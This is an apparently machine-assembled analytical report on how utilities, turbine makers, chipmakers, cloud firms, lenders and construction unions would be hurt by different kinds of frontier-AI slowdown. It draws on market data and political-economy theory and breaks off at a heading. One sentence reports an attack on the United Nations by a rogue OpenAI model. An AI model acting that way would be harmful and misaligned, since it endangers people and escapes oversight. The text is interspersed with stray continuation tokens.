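An independent producer has no rate base. It makes more money when electricity is scarce, even if it builds nothing.

PJM, which runs the grid in Ohio and all or part of twelve other states, pays power plants a daily fee for promising to be available when demand is highest. The fee rose from $29 per megawatt in one auction to $329 two auctions later, and then to $333, the most that federal regulators allowed. These prices come from the online guide *AEP Ohio Data Center Tariff*. An existing 1,000-megawatt plant would have earned about $11 million a year at $29 and $122 million at $333, on top of what it earns from selling electricity.

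The guide attributes 63% of the increase, or $9.3 billion, to data centers. That is about $140 for each of the 67 million or so people PJM serves, though businesses pay much of it. A minimum charge on data centers does not prevent this, because the higher price applies to everyone who buys power in the region. Households can therefore pay more for power because of AI even if every data center pays for its own grid connection.

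Producers can also sign long contracts. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy power for 20 years from a reactor that Constellation is restarting at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Amazon has an $18 billion agreement with Talen, another producer, that runs until 2042. Both buyers are large cloud companies with strong credit, and they owe the money whether or not they use their computers to train new models.

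SB Energy is much more dependent on a single lab. Its Ohio project combines about 10 gigawatts of data-center demand with 10.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation, according to Howland (2026) in *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026) reports that the power plant alone will cost $33 billion. SB Energy has also promised to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission lines, which AEP (2026) says will help keep Ohio residents' rates down.

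OpenAI will start paying rent only as SB Energy completes each part of the campus (OpenAI, 2026). Until then, SB Energy and its financiers carry most of the risk. If OpenAI never moved in, they could try to sell the electricity to the grid. At PJM's price of $333 per megawatt per day, 10.2 gigawatts would earn about $1.2 billion a year in availability fees, or less than 4% of the plant's cost. SB Energy could earn more by selling the electricity, but that much extra supply would push prices down.

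### The queue for turbines

Buyers of large gas turbines now wait years for delivery. When Jaffe (2026) surveyed the industry in August, GE Vernova, one of the three main manufacturers, had orders for delivery as late as 2031. Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 gigawatts and Mitsubishi had 35.

GE Vernova (2026) took $29 billion of new orders in the September quarter, almost twice the amount a year earlier. Its $197 billion backlog equals nearly four years of revenue at the current rate. Its 122 gigawatts of gas turbine orders and reservations include turbines for which customers have only paid to hold a place in the production queue before placing a full order.

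Large cloud companies accounted for about a third of those paid reservations in October 2025, according to Particle News. If they held a third of the whole 122 gigawatts and canceled all of it, GE Vernova would still have 81 gigawatts to build. That is almost seven years' work at the rate of the spring quarter of 2026, when it shipped 3 gigawatts. It could also offer the canceled places to customers further back in the queue.

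This calculation understates GE Vernova's dependence on data centers, because utilities also buy turbines to supply them. AEP has secured about 13 gigawatts of turbines through 2031 (Patel, 2026, *AEP Plans $4 Billion Fuel Cell Power Plant for Google*), and almost all of its contracted growth comes from data centers. If those data center projects fell through, AEP would want fewer turbines.

The larger danger for the manufacturers is expanding too much. To deliver 122 gigawatts by the end of 2031, GE Vernova would have to ship about 23 gigawatts a year, nearly twice its spring rate. The industry expanded for a boom in American gas plants around 2000, and then orders collapsed. In October, GE Vernova's board doubled its limit on share buybacks to $20 billion, which suggests that the company has more cash than it wants to invest in growth this time.

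### Construction unions

OpenAI expects its Ohio campus to create 35,000 construction jobs by 2032 but only 2,500 permanent ones. The project has signed a memorandum of understanding with North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation that represents electricians, pipefitters, ironworkers and other construction workers.

These workers have almost no direct stake in how good OpenAI's next model is. If OpenAI used the finished campus only to run existing models, the electricians who wired it would have earned the same wages. They would lose work if OpenAI decided partway through to build half as many buildings, or if a government stopped construction. Because each project ends, the unions need a steady supply of new ones.

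Construction workers could find some of that work elsewhere, since the same trades build power plants, factories and hospitals, and an electrician can move to another site much more easily than a gas plant can. But 35,000 construction jobs at a single campus are hard to replace locally, particularly in a poor rural area like Pike County.

The county's schools and public services would also have an interest in seeing the buildings finished. Under terms that Pike County (2026) proposed in November, they would receive up to $1.5 billion in place of property taxes. Of that, $120 million is due whether or not any building operates, and the other 92% depends on how many of the 17 planned buildings SB Energy completes.

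### Whether the customer has to be an AI lab

Power companies and construction unions mostly want large projects and customers who will keep paying for a long time. A gigawatt of demand from a steel mill would serve AEP's shareholders as well as a gigawatt from OpenAI, and perhaps better, because a steel mill depends less on the AI market.

Southern's contract with OpenAI shows that the utility has little need for the computers to run at full speed. The contract includes 1 gigawatt of flexible demand, which lets OpenAI's campus use less power when the grid is under strain. Lutz (2026) reports in *Southern Co. contracted large load rises to 17 GW* that this is Southern's first data-center contract with such a provision.

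After the November elections, utility executives talked less about data centers and more about other sources of growth, according to *2026 Q3 earnings roundup* (Lutz, 2026). This was partly public relations, since data centers had become unpopular with voters, but the other sources do exist. Entergy (2026) told investors that its traditional industrial customers also want much more power, and Southern pointed to a planned Audi factory in Georgia.

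Factories use far too little electricity to replace data centers as customers. A car factory might use 50 megawatts, so Georgia would need more than sixty of them to match OpenAI's campus near Savannah. Technology companies also account for more of Entergy's expected growth than any other group of customers.

Utilities therefore have a strong interest in data centers and a much weaker one in frontier AI. AEP could lose OpenAI's Ohio campus and still have more than 70 gigawatts under contract, enough to justify a very large construction program. A rule that stopped new data centers from connecting to the grid would be a far greater threat to it. SB Energy is the exception, because without OpenAI it would have a $33 billion power plant and no tenant.

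## Which slowdowns would cost suppliers money

Most suppliers would lose far more from some kinds of slowdown than from others. AEP, for example, would lose more from a freeze on grid connections than from a pause at OpenAI. In this table, "indifferent" means that a group's income would hardly change in the first year or so.

| | One lab pauses training | Labs agree on a limit | Law caps computing | Government blocks new sites |
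|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | indifferent | lose growth | lose growth, or far more if the law limits chips | lose heavily |
| Google, Amazon and Microsoft | indifferent, though Google might gain | slower growth, more cash | slower growth, more cash | slower growth, higher prices |
| Oracle and specialist AI clouds | indifferent while the lab pays its rent | lose growth | lose growth, but might gain if chips become scarce | might gain on finished sites, lose on unfinished ones |
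| Lenders to finished sites | indifferent | slightly more risk | slightly more risk | might gain |
| Lenders to unfinished sites | indifferent | more risk | more risk | lose heavily |
| Utilities and turbine makers | indifferent | lose some later growth | lose some later growth | lose heavily |
| Owners of existing power plants | indifferent | indifferent | indifferent | lose |
| Construction workers | indifferent | lose later projects | lose later projects | lose first |

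### A pause at one lab

A short pause would cost suppliers very little because the labs reserve most of their computing in advance. For example, Anthropic would still owe the large cloud providers its minimum payments. SpaceX has less protection because Anthropic could leave their deal after paying about $3.75 billion more in rent.

A long pause at OpenAI would be riskier for suppliers than one at Anthropic, because OpenAI can't pay its bills from sales. In the June quarter it had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion, according to 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. Some shareholders were already disappointed with its growth. If a pause convinced investors to stop covering its losses, Oracle could lose rent that OpenAI intended to pay.

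### Limits on every lab

An agreement among the labs to limit how capable their models may become would still let them add machines to serve customers. But each lab buys huge training clusters partly because it expects its rivals to do so, and an agreement would remove some of that pressure. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, points out that a coordinated slowdown could ease the labs' finances, though there is no public evidence that this motivated their calls for one. Any money the labs saved on computing would be lost sales for their suppliers.

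The large cloud companies could do surprisingly well if AI progress slowed. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, expects that they would "just digest what they have." Their revenue could keep rising while they spent less on construction, as happened at Amazon when it built fewer warehouses after the pandemic. Luria thinks Nvidia and CoreWeave would be hurt much more, because their revenue depends on that construction.

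His argument fits Google and Microsoft better than Oracle. Oracle has long leases on unfinished buildings, so it can't simply stop expanding and collect the returns on what it has already built.

Another analyst, Dan Ives, doubted that spending would fall at all. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up, and that China wasn't slowing. Companies outside an agreement would still buy chips, so an agreement that bound fewer labs would cost Nvidia less.

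A law could cap either the size of training runs or the number of chips. If it capped training runs, labs could still buy as many chips as they liked to serve customers, and suppliers would lose about as much as under an agreement that no lab could leave. If it capped chips, Nvidia would lose sales at once, as it did when the US government restricted the H20. Companies that already owned chips might then profit from the shortage, as owners of New York taxi medallions did for decades because the city issued so few.

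### A freeze on new sites

A freeze on data center construction would benefit owners of finished data centers by worsening the shortage that already lets CoreWeave charge more for its older chips. But it would leave CoreWeave with sites it couldn't finish, and banks with the loans they made for those sites.

Power companies would lose most of the demand they expect from data centers. Owners of existing plants would also lose some income, because the rush to connect data centers has raised the fees that the grid operator PJM pays them. Turbine makers' long order books would give them time to find other buyers, but electricians on a half-built campus would need to find other work right away.

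Chipmakers could still sell replacements for old chips in existing buildings, but this business is too small to sustain their current sales. At the October rate, Nvidia's data center sales come to about $430 billion a year, enough to equip 14 gigawatts of new data centers at Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt. If owners replaced their chips every five years, Nvidia would need about 72 gigawatts of existing sites to sell as much in replacements alone. The world probably had less than half that at the end of 2025.

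### Moving chips from training to customers

A lab that stops training can use the same chips to answer customers' requests. How much difference this makes depends on how the lab divides its computing between the two, which labs rarely publish.

Anthropic's gross margin was above 80% before training costs and payments to distributors, according to press reports cited by 杨, so serving customers cost it less than 20 cents per dollar of revenue. On second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, that is at most $2.3 billion, or about 40% of the $5.6 billion it spent on computing. The other 60% or more went to training, experiments and other uses, such as serving free users. These shares are rough because the margin may cover a slightly different period. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion of its $7 billion computing bill on research and training in 2024.

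Suppose a lab rents 1,000 megawatts and uses 400 for customers and 600 for training and research. It then pauses its largest training runs, which frees 300 megawatts.

1. The lab still owes rent on all 1,000 megawatts, so its suppliers lose nothing at first.
2. It moves the 300 free megawatts to customers, whose share grows from 400 to 700. That is an increase of 75%.
3. Customers gradually fill the extra space. Anthropic's sales were running at $47 billion a year at the end of May 2026 and over $65 billion at the end of July, growth of about 18% a month. At that pace, customers would need all 700 megawatts within three and a half months.
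4. After that, the lab has to rent more machines, even though it is still training less than before.

So the pause postpones the lab's next order by a few months. It doesn't permanently reduce the amount of computing the lab needs.

The result depends heavily on how fast demand grows. At only 5% a month, filling the extra space would take almost a year. A lab in that position would probably lower its prices to attract customers sooner. It could afford to, since at an 80% margin each dollar spent on computing brings in at least $5 of revenue.

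Safety work would also use some of the freed chips. 刘 reports that OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models during training and testing takes about 20% as much computing as the model activity being monitored. If the lab in the example began monitoring its remaining 300 megawatts of training at that rate, it would need up to 60 megawatts for monitoring, a fifth of what the pause had freed.

Not all training hardware can easily be switched to serving customers. Training clusters contain expensive networks that let tens of thousands of chips work on one model, and answering customers' questions requires much less networking. But the chips themselves are mostly the same. The switch is easiest for hardware used in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed, because much of that work consists of running the model as it would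 run for a customer. OpenAI paused this kind of training in August 2026.

### How long old chips stay useful

Slower progress could also let owners rent out their existing chips for longer, because larger models would arrive later. A larger model may need more memory than an old chip has, and customers who want the best model then stop renting that chip.

Based on Epoch AI's figures, a one-gigawatt data center would cost about $1.5 billion less per year if its equipment lasted seven years. The saving would go to whoever owns the machines, or to the lenders who would otherwise have to write them down.

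Nvidia would lose roughly as much as the owners gained. If customers replaced $30 billion of hardware every seven years instead of every five, they would spend $4.3 billion a year instead of $6 billion.

A pause at one lab would do little to help old chips hold their value, because Nvidia would keep releasing better chips and other labs would keep releasing larger models to run on them. Old chips would keep much more of their value if all the leading labs slowed down, or if a law delayed new chips.

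### Suppliers have already counted on growth

The example of moving chips assumes that customers will keep arriving, and this is its weak point. Anthropic's sales grew quickly partly because its models kept improving. With no better models to sell, growth might fall well below 5% a month. A short pause would not test this, because labs have finished models waiting for release. OpenAI still expected to release new models soon after its August pause, and Altman said the delay would affect later ones.

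Slower growth in computing capacity hurts the companies that build it much more than those that rent it out. A cloud company with 10 gigawatts of computing that plans to have 15 a year later has to buy hardware for 5 gigawatts. If it lowers its target to 12.5, its capacity still grows by a quarter, but its chip supplier loses half of the expected order.

Investors have also paid for growth in advance. Suppose a supplier earns $10 billion this year, and investors expect its profit to grow 30% a year for five years and then level off. If they want a 10% annual return, they should be willing to pay about $296 billion for the company.

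- If the growth starts one year late, the company is worth $278 billion, or 6% less.
- If profit grows by 20% a year instead of 30%, it is worth $209 billion, or 29% less.

The supplier earns the same $10 billion this year in all three cases. Scott (2026) likewise says in *Musk And Altman Back Amodei's AI Slowdown Call* that slower development would leave most revenue from existing models intact but undermine the growth that investors expect.

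Professional investors disagreed about how serious this was. Those quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) expected little lasting damage, because demand for chips and power still exceeded supply. Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS also doubted that a large slowdown was coming, since the labs had just announced big new investments. But he called the debate a significant new risk for chipmakers, because their share prices already reflected expectations of a very strong buildout, according to APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026).

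Arcuri's point seems stronger. A shortage protects this year's sales, but most of the value in the example above comes from profits more than five years away.

### What share prices did

Share prices give a rough measure of how much investors think suppliers would lose. The January figures below are closing prices, as are the September figures for the S&P 500 and Nvidia.

| News | S&P 500 | Nvidia | Other chipmakers | Clouds | Power and equipment |
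|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 27, 2025: DeepSeek | −1.5% | −17.0% | Broadcom −17.4% | Oracle −13.8%, Microsoft −2.1%, Amazon +0.2% | Vistra −28.3%, Constellation −20.8% |
| April 28, 2026: OpenAI misses targets | – | −3.3% | AMD −5.5%, Arm −7.4% | Oracle over −4%, CoreWeave −3.5% | – |
| September 14, 2026: calls for a slower pace | −0.5% | −3.4% | chip index −5.9% | Alphabet almost +2%, Microsoft +1.6%, Amazon −1.6% (morning) | Siemens Energy and Schneider Electric down (early trading) |

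The fall in January 2025, by far the largest of the three, came after DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released a model that came close to the best American ones and had apparently cost much less to train. Investors feared that labs would need fewer chips and less electricity to make the same progress, not that progress would slow. Suppliers evidently had more to fear from cheaper training than from the later talk of slower progress.

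Power producers fell further than Nvidia that day, although an AI lab accounts for only a small part of their sales. Their shares had risen sharply on hopes of demand from data centers. Amazon, which would save money if it needed fewer chips, ended the day slightly higher.

In April 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that one customer, OpenAI, had missed its targets for users and revenue, and that its finance chief had privately worried about paying for its computing contracts. Oracle's shares were down almost 7% before the exchange opened, then recovered part of that during the day. SoftBank's fell by as much as 11% in Tokyo. Star-Telegram's *One OpenAI report just gut-punched the entire AI trade* (2026), which lists the falls, does not compare them with the wider market, and some may not be closing prices.

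The companies that fell were mostly OpenAI's suppliers and investors, as one would expect if the missed targets were the cause, but such shares often move this much. On October 8, CoreWeave was down 7% and Oracle 5% by early afternoon, while cloud software companies barely moved. Moadel (2026), in *CoreWeave Sinks 7% as Financed AI Buildout Names Sell Off*, attributes the two falls to how the companies had financed their expansion.

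### The first trading day after Amodei's essay

September 14 is the best test of how investors regard a deliberate slowdown, because the heads of several labs had endorsed one over the weekend. According to *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026), the S&P 500 fell by only 0.5%, and more of its companies rose than fell. Shares in chipmakers and their suppliers fell most. Arm, Marvell and Applied Materials lost between 7.1% and 9.7%, and SK Hynix lost more than 6% in Seoul.

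The slowdown calls very likely caused most of the chipmakers' losses that day. Oil also rose above $105 a barrel, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5%. But expensive oil and high interest rates hurt most companies, and they don't explain why cybersecurity firms gained 12 to 14% while chipmakers fell. Software companies that had feared competition from AI also rose, including Adobe, which gained 5.3%.

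Shares in the large cloud companies mostly moved as Luria's argument predicts. Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were both up in the morning. Their prices may have changed by the close, but Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that the communication services sector, which Alphabet and Meta dominate, ended the day 2.8% higher. Amazon was the exception, perhaps because it supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic.

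Prices quoted before the exchange opened were misleading. 杨 lists Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta as down 0.6 to 1.2% then, but all three were up by late morning. An article that relied on the early quotes would have shown every type of supplier losing money.

The evidence on power companies is weaker. In *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*, Sunil (2026) reports that shares in Siemens Energy and Schneider Electric fell in early European trading, but doesn't say by how much. American industrial companies, which include GE Vernova, lost 1.4% on average, but high oil prices could explain some of that loss. SoftBank lost 10.7%, but partly because Altman had just said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026.

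The size of the fall doesn't show how much damage investors thought a slowdown would do, because it also depends on how likely they thought one was. In the valuation example, a one-year delay that everyone considered certain would cut the supplier's value by 6%, and so would a one-in-five chance of growth at 20% instead of 30%. The chip index's fall of 5.9% is consistent with either. Luria, for one, didn't believe a real slowdown had begun, since no lab had announced a halt to training.

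Investors sold Nvidia and SK Hynix on the same day because both companies sell to the same few customers. The joint fall doesn't show that suppliers act together. Airline shares also fall together when oil becomes expensive, and that isn't a sign that the airlines are coordinating.

### How fast prices recovered

After the DeepSeek shock, Nvidia's stock rose almost 9% in a day, but it didn't close above its pre-shock price until June 2025. Oracle also took until June to recover, and Vistra until about the middle of the year. New American tariffs pushed the whole market down in April, so these dates overstate how long investors worried about DeepSeek.

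Nvidia recovered much faster in September 2026. The Dow Jones fell another 328 points the day after the slowdown calls as investors waited for a decision on interest rates (Dittman 2026, *Dow Loses 328 Points While Waiting for the Fed*). The market rallied that Thursday. Nvidia had reached a record high by October 6, which was 16 trading days after its 3.4% loss. Investors may have decided that a slower pace would do little harm, or that the labs wouldn't slow down.

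OpenAI's actual pauses seem to have moved prices even less. Heath (2026) reported the first one in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* at 2:23 p.m. New York time on August 18, about an hour and a half before the market closed. Scott calls September 14 the chip index's worst session since July, so the index must have fallen by less than 5.9% on both August 18 and August 19, though it could still have had a moderate loss.

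Stocks fell on September 28, during the second pause, amid news of the war with Iran and of an attack on the United Nations by a rogue OpenAI model (Dittman 2026, *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI*). Nvidia's share price reached its record high three trading days after that pause ended, so any drop the pause may have caused was gone within the week.

### The larger fall in November

Nvidia's shares fell much more in the autumn than they had after any call for a slower pace. Between October 6 and November 20 they fell 47.5%, while the S&P 500 fell 11.6%, according to Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. On November 20 alone, Nvidia fell 14% and the chip index fell 10.7%.

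Bomey lists several causes, including a scandal that led to Jensen Huang losing his job, the inquiry into Nvidia's accounting, and tighter credit. Voters had also just backed local bans on new data centers. A slowdown of that kind would hurt chipmakers and power companies most, but with so much other bad news, it is impossible to say how much of the fall the vote explains. Power shares also moved a lot for ordinary reasons. GE Vernova, for example, fell 6% on the morning of November 10 because investors were reversing the previous day's gains, which had followed good results at Constellation (Moadel, 2026, *GE Vernova Declines 6% as AI Power Stocks Give Back Monday's Rally*).

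The large cloud companies no longer offered investors a refuge. Microsoft and Meta were both down more than 1% before the market opened on November 20, according to Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026), and the Nasdaq index went on to lose 5.3%. In September, investors had apparently thought these companies would save money if the labs slowed down. In November, many doubted that the data centers already under construction would ever pay for themselves, a problem that a cloud company can't solve by building less next year. AI shares had recovered part of their losses by December 1, according to Choe's *Nvidia and other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026).

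## When firms with a common interest act together

Economists and political scientists have long argued about when firms with a common interest act together, and their theories lead to different predictions for different suppliers.

### Small groups with large stakes

In a democracy, a handful of manufacturers can often win a tariff that millions of consumers pay for. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) attributes this to the sizes of the two groups. A political victory benefits every member of a group, including those who did nothing to win it, so each is tempted to let the others do the work. A member will pay for a whole campaign only if its own gain is larger than the full cost, or F > C/V, where F is the member's share of the group's gain, C is the cost of the campaign and V is the gain to the whole group.

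Suppose a law would cost AI suppliers $100 billion in total, and a $200 million campaign would have a one-in-ten chance of stopping it. The group's expected gain is $10 billion, so C/V, the campaign's cost divided by that gain, is 2%. A chipmaker facing 30% of the loss can expect to gain $3 billion, so it would pay for the whole campaign itself. A small supplier facing 1% of the loss would not, because its expected gain is only $100 million.

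Now suppose the same law is worth $1,000 to each of 100 million households. Together they have as much at stake as the suppliers, and could match the campaign for $2 each. But each household would do better to keep its $2 and hope that the others pay, so they may never raise the money.

Olson also thought that small groups spend less on their common interest than would be best for the group. The chipmaker in the example collects 30 cents of every dollar the group gains, so it stops spending when another dollar of lobbying would bring the group less than $3.33. The group as a whole would benefit from more lobbying. The largest member also pays most of the cost while the others share the benefit, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. If he is right, Nvidia should pay far more than its suppliers to fight a limit on chips.

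Much of the AI supply chain is concentrated enough for this to apply. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures each part of it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares of the companies. Four equal companies score 2,500 and a monopoly scores 10,000. Cloud computing scores 1,410, equivalent to about seven equal companies, and high-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, equivalent to between two and three. A single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. There are many more lenders and utilities, so Olson's theory implies they would find it harder to organize nationally. A single bank with a large loan might still fight for its own project.

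Companies that compete for customers can still lobby together. In Olson's account, companies trying to raise prices want fewer competitors, because one company's sale is another's loss. When the same companies lobby for a favorable law, such as a tax cut, they welcome all the help they can get, because the law benefits them all.

Whether a slowdown gives suppliers a common interest can depend on which firms it affects. A law that capped chip sales would give Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom a reason to work together. A pause at Anthropic alone might send its customers to OpenAI, so OpenAI's suppliers would have little reason to object.

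Olson thought that single industries win favors on matters few other people follow, but that business as a whole is not unusually powerful because it is a large group whose members each leave the work to others. He pointed to the National Association of Manufacturers, where about 5% of the members supplied half the money and whose support politicians sometimes regarded as a "kiss of death". AI suppliers fall somewhere in between, since chipmakers alone are a small group but form a large one together with banks, utilities and construction unions.

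A small group that organizes easily can still lose to a larger one that has finally organized. Splitting up an opponent can therefore weaken it, so Olson's theory is compatible with the old advice to divide and conquer. The two would conflict if small groups were always stronger.

### Influence without lobbying

The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that businesses influence governments even when they don't lobby. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) summarizes a 1982 article in which he argued that many reforms are automatically punished by unemployment or a weaker economy. If a government doubled the minimum wage overnight, for instance, some employers would hire fewer people. They would not have to conspire, or even intend to punish anyone. Officials who foresee this may never propose the reform.

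Political scientists call this structural power. In *Politics is no Match for Business*, Blokland sees an example in how the social democratic government of the German state of Brandenburg dealt with Elon Musk over a new Tesla factory.

AI suppliers have some structural power because they build so much. A law that halved American investment in data centers and computing equipment would cut spending by about 0.7% of GDP. American output would fall by less, since many of the chips come from Taiwan and South Korea. Even so, a president might hesitate to sign such a law before an election.

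Critics replied that Lindblom exaggerated how much the economy depends on companies' investment decisions and underestimated politicians' ability to influence those decisions. A government that capped AI computing could, for example, subsidize power lines or housing to keep construction workers employed. Voters don't always put investment first either. In November 2026, they backed local bans on data centers.

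The structural power Lindblom's theory describes requires no coordination. If a government dropped a proposed cap because it feared a recession, the suppliers would get the outcome they wanted without acting together.

### Owners of the assets at risk

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) describes climate politics as a conflict between owners of assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields, and owners of assets that climate change threatens, such as coastal property. The first group would lose money if governments cut emissions. Most owners have some of each kind of asset, and what they want depends on the mix and on how easily they can exchange one kind for the other.

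This conflict changes as asset values change, because valuable assets give their owners money for lobbying and make officials reluctant to harm them. Climate policy that lowers the value of oil fields also weakens the people most likely to oppose the next climate policy. If governments do nothing, the oil companies keep their influence while coastal property loses value.

The AI equivalents of the oil fields are the chips, data centers, power plants and loans that depend on continued scaling. The other side includes workers whose skills AI could replace, since Colgan and colleagues count labor as an asset, and software companies such as Adobe, whose shares rose when the lab leaders called for a slower pace. A pension fund that owns shares in both Nvidia and Adobe has interests on both sides.

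The assets that depend on scaling differ in how long they last and in what else their owners can do with them:

| Asset | Rough lifetime | What the owner can do if frontier AI slows down |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 3 to 7 years | run existing models for customers |
| Data-center lease | 15 to 20 years | rent the space to other computing customers |
| Gas power plant | 30 to 40 years | sell electricity to anyone on the grid |
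| Loan to a data center | often 5 years or more | collect the payments, or sell the loan |

If a slowdown left all of these assets idle for two years, a chip that lasts five years would lose 40% of its working life, while a gas plant that lasts forty would lose 5%. Chip owners therefore have the most urgent reason to oppose a sudden halt.

But they also have the least to lose from one announced well in advance. If a government announced in 2027 that it would cap AI computing from 2032, most of the chips running in 2027 would have paid for themselves or worn out by the time the cap began. A gas plant that opened in 2027 would still have up to 35 years left, and its owner would need to know who would buy the electricity.

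The theory fits chipmakers less well. Nvidia mostly sells chips rather than owning them, so it would mainly lose future sales in a slowdown. Advance notice wouldn't help it much, except by giving it time to reduce what it has promised to buy from suppliers.

Colgan and colleagues expect the fiercest opposition when an asset is central to its owner's livelihood and could lose all its value, as in a coal-mining town. They call this "existential politics". Most AI suppliers face a less extreme threat, because their chips can still be used to answer customers' questions and their power plants can still supply homes. CoreWeave comes closer, since it might not survive a long fall in demand. So does SB Energy, whose Ohio power plant depends on OpenAI.

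Companies can also change sides. Some carmakers that used to resist climate policies began to support them once they hoped to sell electric cars. A company may even support a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more, which is one reason Microsoft might accept a limit on the most advanced models.

Governments can sometimes pay owners to stop resisting. Britain compensated slave owners when it abolished slavery, which worked politically but is not a moral model. A lab that pauses voluntarily compensates some of its suppliers through its minimum payments. A legal cap would not compensate them unless the law or the contracts required it.

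Green's *Existential Politics* adds that owners of green assets are fewer and politically weaker than owners of fossil assets. She proposes using tax, finance and trade institutions to create more green asset owners. It is harder to identify asset owners who would benefit from limits on AI. Companies that already own chips might profit from a cap on new ones, but most are also building data centers that would lose money under a cap.

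Residents near a proposed data center can organize more easily than the general public because they already share a neighborhood and the noise and higher bills affect them directly. The benefit of a safer AI model is spread over everyone, which may help explain why campaigns against individual sites have made progress while a national limit on training is still only a proposal.

### When united businesses lose

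Smith (2000), in *American Business and Political Power*, found that united businesses usually lost in Congress unless the public agreed with them. He examined well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce had taken a position, according to *American Affairs*.

Smith's explanation is that the issues that unite businesses also get the most attention. Tax rates, air pollution and liability for dangerous products affect voters as well as companies in almost every industry. Voters learn from news coverage what their representatives are doing, and the representatives worry about the next election. Smith found that corporations had the most influence on legislation when they worked with think tanks and similar organizations to change what the public believed.

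Companies wouldn't necessarily do better by disagreeing with each other. Publicity seems to be what hurts them, and a divided industry would face the same voters. Smith also studied laws, whereas regulators whom few people watch make many of the decisions that affect AI suppliers. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that corporations defend their interests best in such "quiet politics".

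A national cap on AI training would be nearly the opposite of quiet politics. Suppliers would probably have to persuade voters that it would eliminate jobs or help China, and lobbying members of Congress might not be enough. They should find it much easier to influence a technical rule about chip packaging. Akimitsu finds that the public focuses most on AI models and cloud companies, the least concentrated parts of the supply chain, and much less on the concentrated industries that supply them.

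Other researchers doubt that "business" is a useful category. Hart (2003), in *Companies in American National Politics*, argues for studying individual companies, because many have their own representatives in Washington. An association's position can also hide disagreements among its members. Colgan and colleagues note that several large companies, including the utilities Exelon and Pacific Gas and Electric, left the US Chamber of Commerce over climate change.

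AI suppliers have had similar disagreements. In Ohio, for example, AEP and four technology companies disagreed over who should pay for empty data centers. The same companies might well oppose a freeze on construction together and then resume their dispute over payment.

### Can invested money prevent a slowdown?

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that capital "will not let the companies slow down", which is a much stronger claim than any of these theories supports. They argue that the part of Anthropic's computing already built "cannot be taken back", and that investors have priced the rest on the assumption that AI will keep advancing quickly.

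This is good evidence that investors would dislike a slowdown, but it doesn't show how they would prevent one. Investors can't threaten to withdraw money that they can't take back. The owner of a finished data center can complain when its tenant pauses training, but it has already paid for the building and usually wants to keep the tenant.

Investors have more power over a lab that needs new money. OpenAI still loses money, so investors could make a long pause very difficult for it by refusing to invest again. Anthropic needs them less, although its obligations will grow. The claim is therefore more plausible for OpenAI than for Anthropic, which Rosenbacke and colleagues use as their example.

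Taken literally, the claim is wrong even for OpenAI, which paused twice in 2026 despite the capital invested in it. But both pauses were short and cost suppliers very little, so they don't show how investors would respond to a year-long pause.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also write that each company can slow its own pace but not its rivals'. A lab that stopped alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, which is a good reason to keep going even without outside investors. If the labs don't slow down, competition may be the reason, and the size of their contracts isn't enough to determine whether it is.

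It is more defensible to claim that large investments make a long slowdown more expensive, and therefore less likely. The paper describes its account as being about how companies, capital and countries "are arranged", not about greed. That sounds more like Lindblom's structural power than like investors working together.

### Three tests for a bloc

These theories suggest three things to look for before calling the suppliers a powerful bloc.

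For companies to belong to a bloc against a decision, that decision has to cost each of them money. Contracts and accounts can show whether it would, but the answer differs for each kind of slowdown. A company that expects to gain from the decision doesn't belong in the bloc, even if it sells to the same labs as the others.

Coordinated action means that companies do something together, such as funding a joint campaign or agreeing not to supply a lab that pauses. Two companies that send similar letters to Congress may simply have similar interests. The evidence of coordination is stronger if they planned the letters together, or if one company gives up something for a goal that mainly helps the others. Joining a trade association is weak evidence, because companies also join for statistics, technical advice and help collecting bills.

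The companies' actions must change what a government or lab decides. If a proposal fails after suppliers oppose it, that isn't enough evidence, because voters may have opposed it too. Better evidence would be a regulator that dropped a rule after a joint campaign and cited the companies' objections as its reason, or a pair of similar proposals where only the one suppliers fought was defeated.

Companies form a bloc if they would suffer a common loss and they act together to prevent it. The bloc has power if it changes the outcome. A government could also abandon a cap on AI scaling simply because it feared losing investment, even if the suppliers had not coordinated. In that case, breaking up their lobbying groups would not reduce their influence.

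## What suppliers can do to a lab that slows down

Suppliers own an eighth or more of both OpenAI and Anthropic, but they have very few of the powers that usually come with such a stake, which often include a seat on the board. If they could make a lab speed up again themselves, they wouldn't need a government's help to stop a slowdown.

### Votes at Anthropic

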